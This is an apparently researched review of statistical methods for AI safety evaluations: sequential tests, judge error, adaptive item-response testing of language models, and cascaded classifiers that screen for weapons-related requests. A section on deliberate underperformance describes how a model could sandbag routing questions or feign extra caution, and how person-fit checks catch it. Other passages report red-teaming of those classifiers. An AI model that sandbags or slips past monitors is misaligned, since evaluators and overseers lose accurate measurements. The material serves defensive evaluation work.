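One way to construct a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible failure rate. For each candidate rate, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the results at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If it is true, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. When a gambler reaches $20, the evaluators rule out that rate, and the rates that remain form the interval. In the terms of the previous section, the gambler's money is a product of e-values.

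The freedom to stop early makes the interval wider. In one simple construction, each gambler spreads their bets evenly over all the other possible rates. After 1,000 clean runs, this gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.0%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three for a sample size fixed in advance. Reaching 0.3% takes about 3,700 clean runs. Evaluators who expect few failures can get a lower limit by placing most of the bets on low rates. With bets centred on a rate of about 1%, the limit after 1,000 clean runs falls to about 0.5%.

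Hsu and Shekhar used confidence sequences to measure a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. Their method predicts from earlier models' answers how likely the new model is to get each question right, then uses the predictions to place the bets and to decide which question to ask next. If the predictions are poor, the interval shrinks more slowly but remains valid.

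The method was tested on simulated models answering 500 questions, to see how many each model had to answer before the interval was narrower than a target width, which ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Two ways of betting were compared. One makes the money grow as fast as possible when the predictions are exactly right. The other bets on a running estimate of accuracy, and performed better when the new model differed from the earlier ones. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and choosing them at random often did about as well as the adaptive rules.

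The paper is preliminary, and its results come only from simulations. Its targets suit measuring benchmark accuracy better than measuring rare failures, because an interval 5 points wide could contain both a 1% and a 5% failure rate. Wald's test can usually tell those two rates apart in about 100 runs.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These guarantees assume that evaluators know whether each run failed. If a judge decides, the test applies to the rate at which the judge reports failures, which depends on its sensitivity and false positive rate as well as on the true rate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and people remove all its false alarms. If the true failure rate is 5%, the reported rate is then 4%. Wald's test of 1% against 5% is designed to miss such a model 5% of the time, but now misses it 13.5% of the time. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the reported rate is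 3% and the test misses the model 36% of the time. A confidence sequence also depends on the judge. It protects against stopping at a convenient moment, but with the 80% judge its intervals narrow around 4%, and after enough runs they will exclude the true rate of 5%.

If the evaluators know the judge's sensitivity, they can restore the guarantee by testing the rates that the judge would report. With a sensitivity of 80%, they would test 0.8% against 4%, which takes 90 clean runs instead of 72. Correcting for false alarms by calculation instead of human review takes many more runs. A judge with the same sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate reports failures in 5.75% of runs when the true rate is 1%, and in 8.75% when it is 5%. Distinguishing these rates takes roughly 400 runs on average, while a perfect judge needs an average of 113 runs when the true rate is 1% and 79 when it is 5%.

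This adjustment has the same weakness as the earlier corrections for judge error, because the judge may be less accurate on the new model than on the model on which its accuracy was measured.

### Mixing AI scores with human labels

Human labels avoid the judge's errors but cost more. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, extend Wald's test to use both human labels and an AI judge's verdicts. Their method, SCALE, goes through a pool of items one at a time. For each item, it asks either a person or the judge, and after the judge's verdict it may ask a person to check the same item. Every answer adds to a running score like Wald's, and the test stops when the score reaches a bound.

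Each answer's weight in the score depends on how reliable the answer is. In Ham and colleagues' main simulation, the two candidate rates are 10% and 20%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The judge therefore flags 26% of items at the lower rate and 32% at the higher. A flag from the judge adds ln(0.32/0.26), or 0.21, to the score, while a failure that a person finds directly adds ln(2), or 0.69. If a person confirms the judge's flag, the score rises by another 0.49, for the same total of 0.69.

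This weighting also shows which items are most useful for a person to check. At a true rate of 20%, checking an item the judge flagged moves the score towards the right answer by 0.080 on average, more than five times the 0.014 for an item it passed. SCALE uses this measure to select which of the judge's verdicts to send to a person.

SCALE's bounds are slightly wider than Wald's, which makes the limits on the error rates exact instead of approximate. The method also reserves part of the error allowance for a fallback test, which gives the verdict if the pool runs out before the score reaches a bound. Ham and colleagues prove that, as the permitted error rates approach zero, the ratio of SCALE's average cost to the lowest possible cost approaches one.

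In the simulation, acquiring an item and having the judge score it each cost one unit. When a human label cost ten units and both error rates were 1%, SCALE cost 1,093 units on average, compared with 1,718 for using only people and 2,021 for using only the judge. SCALE therefore saved 36% over the cheaper alternative. With error rates of 0.01%, it saved 39%.

The saving depends heavily on the price of a human label. It was 20% at five units and 21% at 20 units. At two units SCALE was no cheaper than using only people, and at 50 units it was no cheaper than using only the judge. Many safety evaluations are probably close to the 50-unit case. If a judge costs $0.10 per transcript, as in the running example, an expert who spends ten minutes on each transcript would cost more than 50 times as much at any wage above $30 an hour. The test would then rely almost entirely on the judge, and its guarantee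 would depend on knowing the judge's error rates.

SCALE also requires evaluators to acquire the whole pool of items at the start, so stopping early saves the cost of grading the remaining items but not of producing them. In the main simulation, the pool accounted for 410 of the 1,093 units of cost. When each item is a long agent run, Wald's original procedure of generating one run at a time could save more.

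Ham and colleagues assume that human labels are always correct and that items are independent. Their simulations also assume that evaluators know the judge's error rates. For evaluators who don't know these rates, they add a pilot study in which people and the judge label the same items, and widen the bounds to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The pilot continues until it contains a chosen number of both failures and passes. This is manageable when failures are common, but at a failure rate of 1%, finding 100 failures would take about 10,000 human labels. A fixed test of 1% against 5% that uses only human labels needs 181.

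## Choosing test items by difficulty

A sequential test uses the results so far to decide when to stop. Many educational tests also use them to decide what to ask next. In a two-stage test, everyone first takes a short routing test, and their score determines whether they continue with an easier or a harder module. In a computerized adaptive test, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. Test designers call the questions items, but the test taker is the one who passes through the stages. Routing errors occur just as screening errors do, but they do less damage because everyone goes on to a second stage.

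### Lord's two-stage tests

Lord (1969), in *A Theoretical Study of Two-Stage Testing*, calculated how well nearly 200 designs would measure people of different ability. In one of the better designs, everyone answers 11 questions of medium difficulty and then one of four 49-question modules. People with 0 to 2 right answers get the easiest module, those with 3 to 5 get the next easiest, and so on.

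Lord compared designs by their information, a measure of precision that grows in proportion to a test's length. For people of medium ability, an ordinary test of 60 medium-difficulty questions has slightly more information than the two-stage test (about 38 against 35). For people far from the middle, Lord's formula gives the ordinary test about 16 and the two-stage test about 31, so the ordinary test would have to be nearly twice as long to measure them as precisely. Choosing all 60 questions one at a time was only slightly better for these people, and in practice would need a bank of about 600 questions instead of just over 200.

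Many designs that looked sensible in advance performed badly. A routing test that is too short sends people to the wrong module, and one that is too long leaves too few questions for the second stage. When people could get a fifth of the answers right by guessing, none of about 75 two-stage designs matched the best question-by-question method across the whole range of ability.

### How much a question reveals

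The theory behind these designs is item response theory. It places each test taker's ability (θ) and each question's difficulty (b) on the same scale. The two-parameter model also gives each question a discrimination (a), which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The information in one question is:

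I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

A question therefore reveals most when the result is hardest to predict:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total. With a discrimination of 1, a standard error of 0.3 takes 45 questions that match the test taker's ability, or about 2.4 times as many (106) if the questions are two units too easy or too hard. This ratio rises with discrimination, to about 14 at a discrimination of 2.

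### What misrouting costs

A simpler version of Lord's design has 11 routing questions at difficulty 0 and two 49-question modules at −1 and +1. All questions have a discrimination of 1, and people with five or fewer right answers get the easier module. Someone with ability +1 should get the harder module but has a 4.8% chance of getting the easier one. Their test then has a total information of 7.3 instead of 14.4, and a standard error of 0.37 instead of 0.26. They would need to answer 68 more easy questions to reach the same precision.

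Misrouting mainly costs precision and need not bias the estimate. The usual method finds the ability that makes all the recorded answers most probable:

likelihood(θ) = probability of the routing answers at θ × probability of the second-module answers at θ

The choice of module adds no further factor to the formula, because the routing answers determine it whatever the person's ability. The missing-at-random condition therefore holds by design. The formula also accounts for difficulty, so 43 right answers out of 49 in the easier module and 24 or 25 out of 49 in the harder one both give an ability estimate of about +1.

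Misrouted people get low estimates on average, because only those with an unlucky start are misrouted. In this example, they get about five routing questions right when their ability predicts eight, and their final estimate is about 0.4 too low. If they took the harder module after the same bad start, their estimate would still be 0.2 too low. But only one person in 20 is misrouted, and the others' estimates are very slightly high on average. Across everyone with an ability of +1, the average estimate is within about 0.01 of the truth.

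*An Investigation of the Impact of Misrouting Under Two-Stage Multistage Testing* (Kim and Moses, 2014) simulated a large group of people taking every possible route through a test with three second-stage modules. Misrouting generally had a minimal effect, even when the modules differed greatly in difficulty. A fully adaptive test can recover from misrouting even faster, because each answer can change the route.

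A safety screen that discards items has no such protection, because those items never reach the judge. To get the benefit of routing, evaluators would have to give low-scoring transcripts a cheaper second check instead of discarding them.

### When routing does bias the result

The argument above depends on the response model. If test takers can guess and the model doesn't account for guessing, a lucky answer to a hard question raises the ability estimate too much. The two-parameter model also assumes that a more able test taker has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption for language models, because they can differ systematically in which questions are easier for them.

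Even with the right model, the rule for selecting questions can affect whether the ability estimate converges to the true value. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that always choosing the most informative question makes the estimate converge to the true ability if all questions have the same discrimination. If discriminations differ, the estimate may not converge to the true ability unless the rule is modified.

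Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, explain that adaptive tests usually treat the questions' estimated parameters as exact, which makes the reported standard errors too small. Large errors in the parameters can also make the ability estimates less accurate, because the program tends to pick questions whose discrimination looks high by chance. The same selection effect made the worst prompts look worse than they were.

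Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. The language model is the test taker, and a "right" answer is one that scores well on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request. When they estimated the parameters from half of the models, the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised that share to 68%.

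#### Questions that measure different abilities

Routing also assumes that both stages measure the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one general safety ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a routing test made of harmful requests would be little help in choosing truthfulness questions that suit a model.

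Models that do better on one safety measure sometimes do worse on another. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. A program that treated both kinds of prompt as measures of one ability could give a high score to a model that refuses nearly everything.

#### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it performs badly on purpose. Suppose a model with an ability of +1 deliberately fails all 11 routing questions and then answers the easier module honestly. Its estimated ability falls to about 0.15, and it never sees the harder questions. Evaluators who compared the stages would notice, because a model of that ability has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing all 11. But if the model underperformed consistently in both stages, its answers would look like those of an honest, weaker model.

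Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this kind of check on safety prompts, where the deception runs in the opposite direction, making models look safer than usual. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. A person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a given ability, flagged 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm. It flagged 97% when a trigger phrase set off the extra caution, but only 35% when the model was extra cautious throughout.

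Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. This works only if the model wasn't sandbagging when the earlier estimate was made. The person-fit threshold also flagged 10% of ordinary models, so if one model in 100 were sandbagging, more than nine in ten of its flags would be false. The experiment used models that followed an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a scheming model might be harder to catch.

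### Adaptive tests of language models

Most adaptive evaluations of language models have measured capabilities. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) estimated question parameters from 102 models and then tested six others repeatedly during training. Fluid Benchmarking selects the question that is most informative at the model's current estimated ability and updates the estimate after each answer.

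Hofmann and colleagues tested how well a model's results on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places with ten adaptively chosen questions, 20.0 with ten random questions, and 9.1 with 500 random questions. Part of the gain from adaptive testing came from scoring with item response theory, which reduced the error for ten random questions to 14.1 places.

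ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, stops when the standard error is small enough, after at least 30 questions. They estimated its parameters from a pool of over 3,000 models. At the strictest setting it performed as follows on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average number of questions | Average error in accuracy | Average error with 100 random questions |
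|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

The errors are percentage-point differences from the accuracy on the full benchmark. ATLAS used less than 1% of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions, but 100 random questions did nearly as well. Adaptive selection itself therefore saved roughly 30% to 60% of the questions, and the rest of the saving came from using a small sample.

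The standard errors also appear too small. ATLAS's target standard error was 0.1 on the ability scale, which implies an average absolute error of about 0.08 if errors are normally distributed. On HellaSwag, its ability estimates differed from the full-benchmark estimates by an average of 0.157. Errors in the question parameters could explain part of that gap.

Neither evaluation included a test of harmful behaviour. The closest was TruthfulQA, which both used and which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

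#### Safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They looked for the smallest number of prompts that ranked ten held-out models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 (1 would be the same order). The last column shows the correlation for an equal number of random prompts:

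| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed by the adaptive test | Correlation with random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection clearly helped on three of the six benchmarks. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

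Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured the error in the score. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 50 prompts, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests lose their advantage because benchmarks have few highly discriminating prompts, which the tests soon use up.

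*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that the chosen questions may not represent the full benchmark. For safety tests, this could hide a model's unusual weaknesses. An adaptive test uses a model's responses to a few prompts to estimate its responses to hundreds, so it can easily miss a model that is unsafe on only one narrow topic.

Preparing the question bank can also discard items that evaluators later need. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model had behaved the same way, because they don't help distinguish those models. But if every earlier model refused a dangerous request, evaluators would especially want to know if a new model complied with it. A sensible precaution is to also test every new model on a random sample of the removed prompts.

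Hofmann and colleagues point out a related problem with testing very capable models. Questions that no earlier model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't be ranked. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly. When Li and colleagues used item parameters estimated from models released before May 2024 to test later ones on a science benchmark, the average error in accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a random split of models.

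### Passing or failing a model

Evaluators may only need to know whether a model's ability is above a pass mark. The best questions for this have a difficulty near the pass mark, even if the model's ability is far from it. Evaluators can then use Wald's sequential test to compare the hypothesis that the model's ability is slightly below the mark with the hypothesis that it is slightly above.

Suppose the pass mark is 0, and evaluators want at most a 5% chance of error for models half a unit above or below it. With a discrimination of 1 and questions at difficulty 0, the test stops when the model has six more right answers than wrong ones, or six more wrong than right:

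| Distance from the pass mark | Average number of questions | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – |
| 0.5 | 22 | 95% |
| 1 | 13 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8 | over 99.9% |

Deciding whether a model passes takes few questions if its ability is far from the pass mark. A model exactly at the mark needs many questions and still gets an arbitrary verdict. Estimating ability to within a standard error of 0.3, by contrast, takes at least 45 questions for every model. Question difficulty matters most for models near the pass mark. For a model half a unit above it, a question at the pass mark provides about twice as much evidence as a question two units harder.

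Stopping early also makes routing errors more serious, because no later answers can correct them. If the 11-question routing test alone decided the result, and passing required six right answers, 20% of models half a unit above the mark would fail. Lord describes an alternative for selecting people, in which only borderline candidates take a second test. If models with three to eight right answers took a second test, only 0.4% of models half a unit above the mark would fail at the first stage.

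None of these four evaluations reports how often a shortened test gives the same pass or fail result as the full benchmark. A high rank correlation doesn't show this, because a test can rank models correctly and still place some on the wrong side of the pass mark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 25-prompt test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 95%, a model that would score 92% on the full benchmark has about a 26% chance of passing the short test.

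## Experiments with cheap classifiers placed before expensive ones

Most of the cascade figures so far have come from assumed error rates. Since 2025, several teams have built cascades to screen what users send to language models and tested them on prompts or conversations with known labels. Researchers can run both stages on every item in these tests, so they can compare the cascade with each stage alone and count the harmful items that the first stage misses.

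### Probes and retrained layers before a large classifier

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for a low-compute way to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. The Anthropic team trained its classifiers on about 70,000 prompts written by language models, half of them harmful. The test set had over 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were variations on a fixed list of dangerous questions, and 2,500 came from earlier red-teaming, where they had drawn a harmful response from a model. The harmless test prompts included many that look harmful, so false positive rates in the test were probably higher than they would be for ordinary users.

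The second stage was a classifier as large as the model it protected. For the first stage, the team tried smaller separate classifiers and two methods that reuse computation the protected model does anyway. One was a probe that scored every token and took the highest value of a moving average, so that a short harmful passage in a long prompt would still stand out. The other method retrained only the final layer of the large model and left the rest unchanged.The team used the same cost formula as for the running example's cascade, but counted only harmless prompts, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. Anthropic keeps its models' true costs confidential, so the team used illustrative values. With those values, a tenfold saving limits how many harmless prompts each first stage can pass on:

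| First stage | Cost, as a share of the large classifier's | Harmless prompts it can pass on for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Second smallest | 2% | 8% |
| Single retrained layer | 4.25% | 5.75% |
| Second largest | 9% | 1% |
| Largest separate first stage | 25% | not possible |

The probe and the single retrained layer worked best as first stages. Both reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, which the team measured as average sensitivity at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The retrained layer was generally more accurate, and on its own it slightly outperformed the separate classifier at 25% compute. But a cascade can't use less compute than its first stage, so the probe was the better choice when total compute had to stay below 5%.

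If evaluators had tested only on data that resembled the training set, they could easily have picked a worse screen. On that data, the retrained layers had clearly larger errors than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test set.

### How the first threshold changes accuracy

With a loose first threshold, the cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone at the same false positive rate. The screen can only remove flags, but some of the prompts it removes are harmless ones that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged. The large classifier can therefore use a looser threshold and catch more harmful prompts.

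In the running example, the screen and the judge together catch 85.5% of harmful transcripts with a false positive rate of 0.1%, if their errors are independent. The judge alone would need a stricter threshold to reach that rate, which would lower its sensitivity from 95% to 73% if its scores for harmful and harmless transcripts form bell curves of equal width. The cascade's advantage depends on the two stages making different mistakes, which is also how Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain their result. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the cascade's false positive rate rises to 0.4%. It then catches 86% of harmful transcripts, compared with 85% for the judge alone at the same false positive rate.

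A strict first threshold can make the cascade worse than the screen alone. Suppose the running example's screen is set to flag 1% of harmless transcripts. It then sends the judge 73 of the 100 harmful ones, so the cascade can't find more than 73, whatever threshold the judge uses. Evaluators who could accept a 5% false positive rate would find 90 by using the screen alone.

This happens because the design treats everything below the first threshold as harmless and does not use the first stage's score afterwards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest combining the two scores, or letting the first stage decide the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and pass on only the uncertain ones. Later experiments have tried both. A fixed test set cannot show how well any of these designs would resist people trying to defeat it, because inputs chosen to pass the screen never reach the second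 stage.

### High-stakes conversations and cybersecurity prompts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combined the two classifiers' scores. They looked for conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on about 6,500 conversations from six other datasets. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team dropped those it rated ambiguous, so the test set was probably easier to classify than ordinary traffic.

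At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The team considered neither good enough to act on alone where false alarms affect users. In their cascade, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model also scored the ones on which the probe was least certain. The final score for those conversations was the average of the two scores.

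The cascade typically matched a language model's accuracy at a half to a third of the cost. For example, it did as well when it sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as when it sent all of them. Adding a model less accurate than the probe also helped, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. However, no cascade beat the best result from the most accurate language model, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

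These savings are not directly comparable with Anthropic's tenfold figure. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured compute only on harmless prompts, most of which a good screen can clear, while McKenzie and colleagues used a test set in which half the conversations were high-stakes.

Kramár and colleagues had the probe classify prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested this design on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. Their error measure weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that measure, Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and their chosen probe 2.64%. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either did alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash.

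Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model raised the error, because the model was replacing good verdicts with worse ones. A more capable model was not always a better second stage either. Cascades with Flash did better at every level of cost than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its own, Pro missed 16% of the short attack prompts, while Flash missed 9%.

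The differences between these cascades are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues also used the test data to draw the curve of error against cost. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one setting, but the lowest point on such a curve is partly luck and tends to understate the true error. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost than that a cascade is more accurate than Flash.

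### A cascade on production traffic

Anthropic later built a cascade for everyday use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Besides measuring cost and refusals, they paid people to try to get past each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one strategy drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

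| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade of separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
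| Production system, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reported 40-fold saving compares the production system with the single classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the earlier system, the saving is about 29-fold. Cascading accounts for only part of the saving. The single classifier cost 5.4 times as much as the two-stage cascade, but switching to an updated second-stage model alone would have cut the cost threefold, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of about 1.8.

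The first stage of that cascade cost about a third as much per item as the second, but it processed all traffic while the second processed only about 10%, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that cost and reduced the share of traffic escalated to 5.5%, which cut the production system's cost by another factor of eight.

The production system combines two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, explains that the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it escalates requests instead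 of refusing them.

Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' refusal rate of 0.38%, a figure from an earlier study. In the comparison above, the earlier system's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the production system. Because the 0.05% is a share of all traffic, it sets an upper limit on how many harmless requests the system would refuse, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones it would miss.

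The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the production system were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, testers making 198,000 attempts would have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. If it were only as robust as the earlier system, the chance would be about 12%. The rewards, questions and protected models also changed between some of the tests.

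The team also tested a probe and a classifier on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers. On this set, a cascade of the two resisted attacks better than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which supports the earlier advice to make the stages different. But the team measured this correlation on attempts to obtain harmful information, so it doesn't show whether the two stages wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges.

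### Which items to escalate

These cascades use different rules for what to send to the second stage:

| Rule | Items sent to the second stage | Screening errors that the second stage can correct |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Those above a threshold | False alarms |
| High uncertainty | Those with scores in the middle | Borderline misses and false alarms |
| Expected benefit | Those on which the second stage is likely to do better | Any predictable error, even a confident one |

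Anthropic's cascades pass items that score high on the first classifier to the next one, and OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor works similarly. This design suits cases where harmful items are rare, because few harmless items score high.

Kramár and colleagues treat an item as uncertain, and escalate it, when its score falls between two thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues instead rank all the items by score and escalate those closest to the median, because their probe's scores were not reliable as probabilities. The median is roughly where the probe is undecided if half the items are cases, as in their test set, but in ordinary traffic the median item is plainly harmless. In the running example, sending the judge the 40% of transcripts closest to the median would give it fewer than one of the 100 harmful ones on average, while sending it the 5% with the highest scores would give it about 90.

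A probe's uncertainty also doesn't show whether the second stage would do any better. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, the probe correctly rated a report of a wrist scan as low-stakes, but its score was close enough to the median for the uncertainty rule to escalate the report, and the second stage wrongly rated it as high-stakes. In the other, the probe was confident that a high-stakes conversation was harmless, so the uncertainty rule didn't escalate it, although the second stage would have corrected the mistake.

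Their alternative is to estimate how much the second stage would help:

delegation value = second stage's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

A positive delegation value means replacing the probe's score would bring the result closer to the correct label. That label is unknown when a new item arrives, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations. They escalate an item if the prediction is above a threshold. Each decision depends only on the item itself, so the method works on live traffic, whereas ranking by distance from the median requires a whole batch.

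Pona and colleagues tested this on four of the high-stakes datasets. When both rules could escalate up to 35% of items and the second stage was strong, their rule was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. The advantage was 6.6 points when the second stage was less accurate than the probe. In that case, their rule stopped escalating at about 35% of items even when allowed 80%, while the uncertainty rule escalated the full 80%.

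The predictions were only moderately good. Their rank correlation with the true delegation value was 0.33 for the strong second stage and 0.57 for the weak one. For rare harmful behaviour, the second probe would also need examples that the first probe misses, which evaluators usually lack.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Evaluators often choose a threshold by trying several on labeled data and keeping the cheapest one that meets their target. This is unreliable because some thresholds meet the target by luck. Calibrate-Then-Delegate instead uses a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which allows for chance in a sample of any size. To guarantee an accuracy of at least 80%, it works as follows:

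1. Use one set of labeled items to choose candidate thresholds and put them in order, starting with the one that seems most accurate.
2. Run the cascade with the first threshold on a separate calibration set. Calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true accuracy were only 80%.
3. If that probability is 10% or less, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
4. From the certified thresholds, choose the one that escalates the fewest items.

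The chance of certifying any threshold with a true accuracy below 80% is at most 10%, no matter how many candidates there are. The procedure can certify such a threshold only if it certifies the first one of that kind in the list, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The evaluators therefore don't need a Bonferroni correction, but they have to fix the order before they look at the calibration set.

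The experiment had about 555 calibration items. To pass, a threshold could produce at most about 98 errors, which is an observed accuracy of 82.3%. The extra 2.3 points are the safety margin. Pona and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data and compared it with accepting any threshold whose observed accuracy was at least 80%:

| | Learn-then-Test | Observed accuracy only |
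|---|---|---|
| Splits in which accuracy on new items fell below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of items escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy on new items | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The guarantee held, but it more than doubled the number of items escalated. No threshold passed in a third of the splits, so evaluators would have needed more calibration labels or a lower target. The same procedure can instead guarantee a limit on the share of items escalated. The full method exceeded a 30% limit in 3% to 4% of splits.

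Neither guarantee is enough for rare failures. In the running example, a cascade that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for accuracy and warns that it does not cover precision or sensitivity. In one of the paper's tests, with a rare target category, the cascade was 90.7% accurate, but its other published scores imply an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of only about 0.24 for that category.

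### Guarantees against a model's labels

A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels in the calibration set. Pona and colleagues used datasets labeled by GPT-4o, so their 80% measures agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues had checked some of those labels by hand and found them mostly consistent with people's judgments.

A semantic filter searches a collection for documents that fit a description in ordinary language, such as medical abstracts that report a randomised trial. A small model screens the documents, and a large one, called the oracle, decides the uncertain ones. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) tested 20 queries on each of three collections of about 10,000 documents, with a target accuracy of 90%. Their method met the target on 19 of the 20 queries in each collection and was 1.6 to 2.0 times faster than the best earlier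 method.

Kim and colleagues measure accuracy as agreement with the oracle, Llama 3.1 70B. They treat its answers as correct by definition, so no person checked whether they were right. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) also uses the large model's answers as reference labels. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) calls this assumption reasonable when the large model is much more accurate than the small one. Agreement may be enough for someone who would otherwise run the large model on everything and only wants the same answers for less money, but safety evaluators can't learn from it how many harmful items they will miss.

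He and colleagues give the relationship between the two kinds of accuracy:

accuracy against the truth ≥ agreement with the oracle − share of items the oracle gets wrong

If a cascade agrees with its oracle on 95% of items and the oracle is wrong on 8%, the cascade's accuracy could be as low as 87% (95% − 8%). To calculate this minimum, evaluators need an upper bound on the oracle's error rate, which has to come from labels that the oracle didn't produce.

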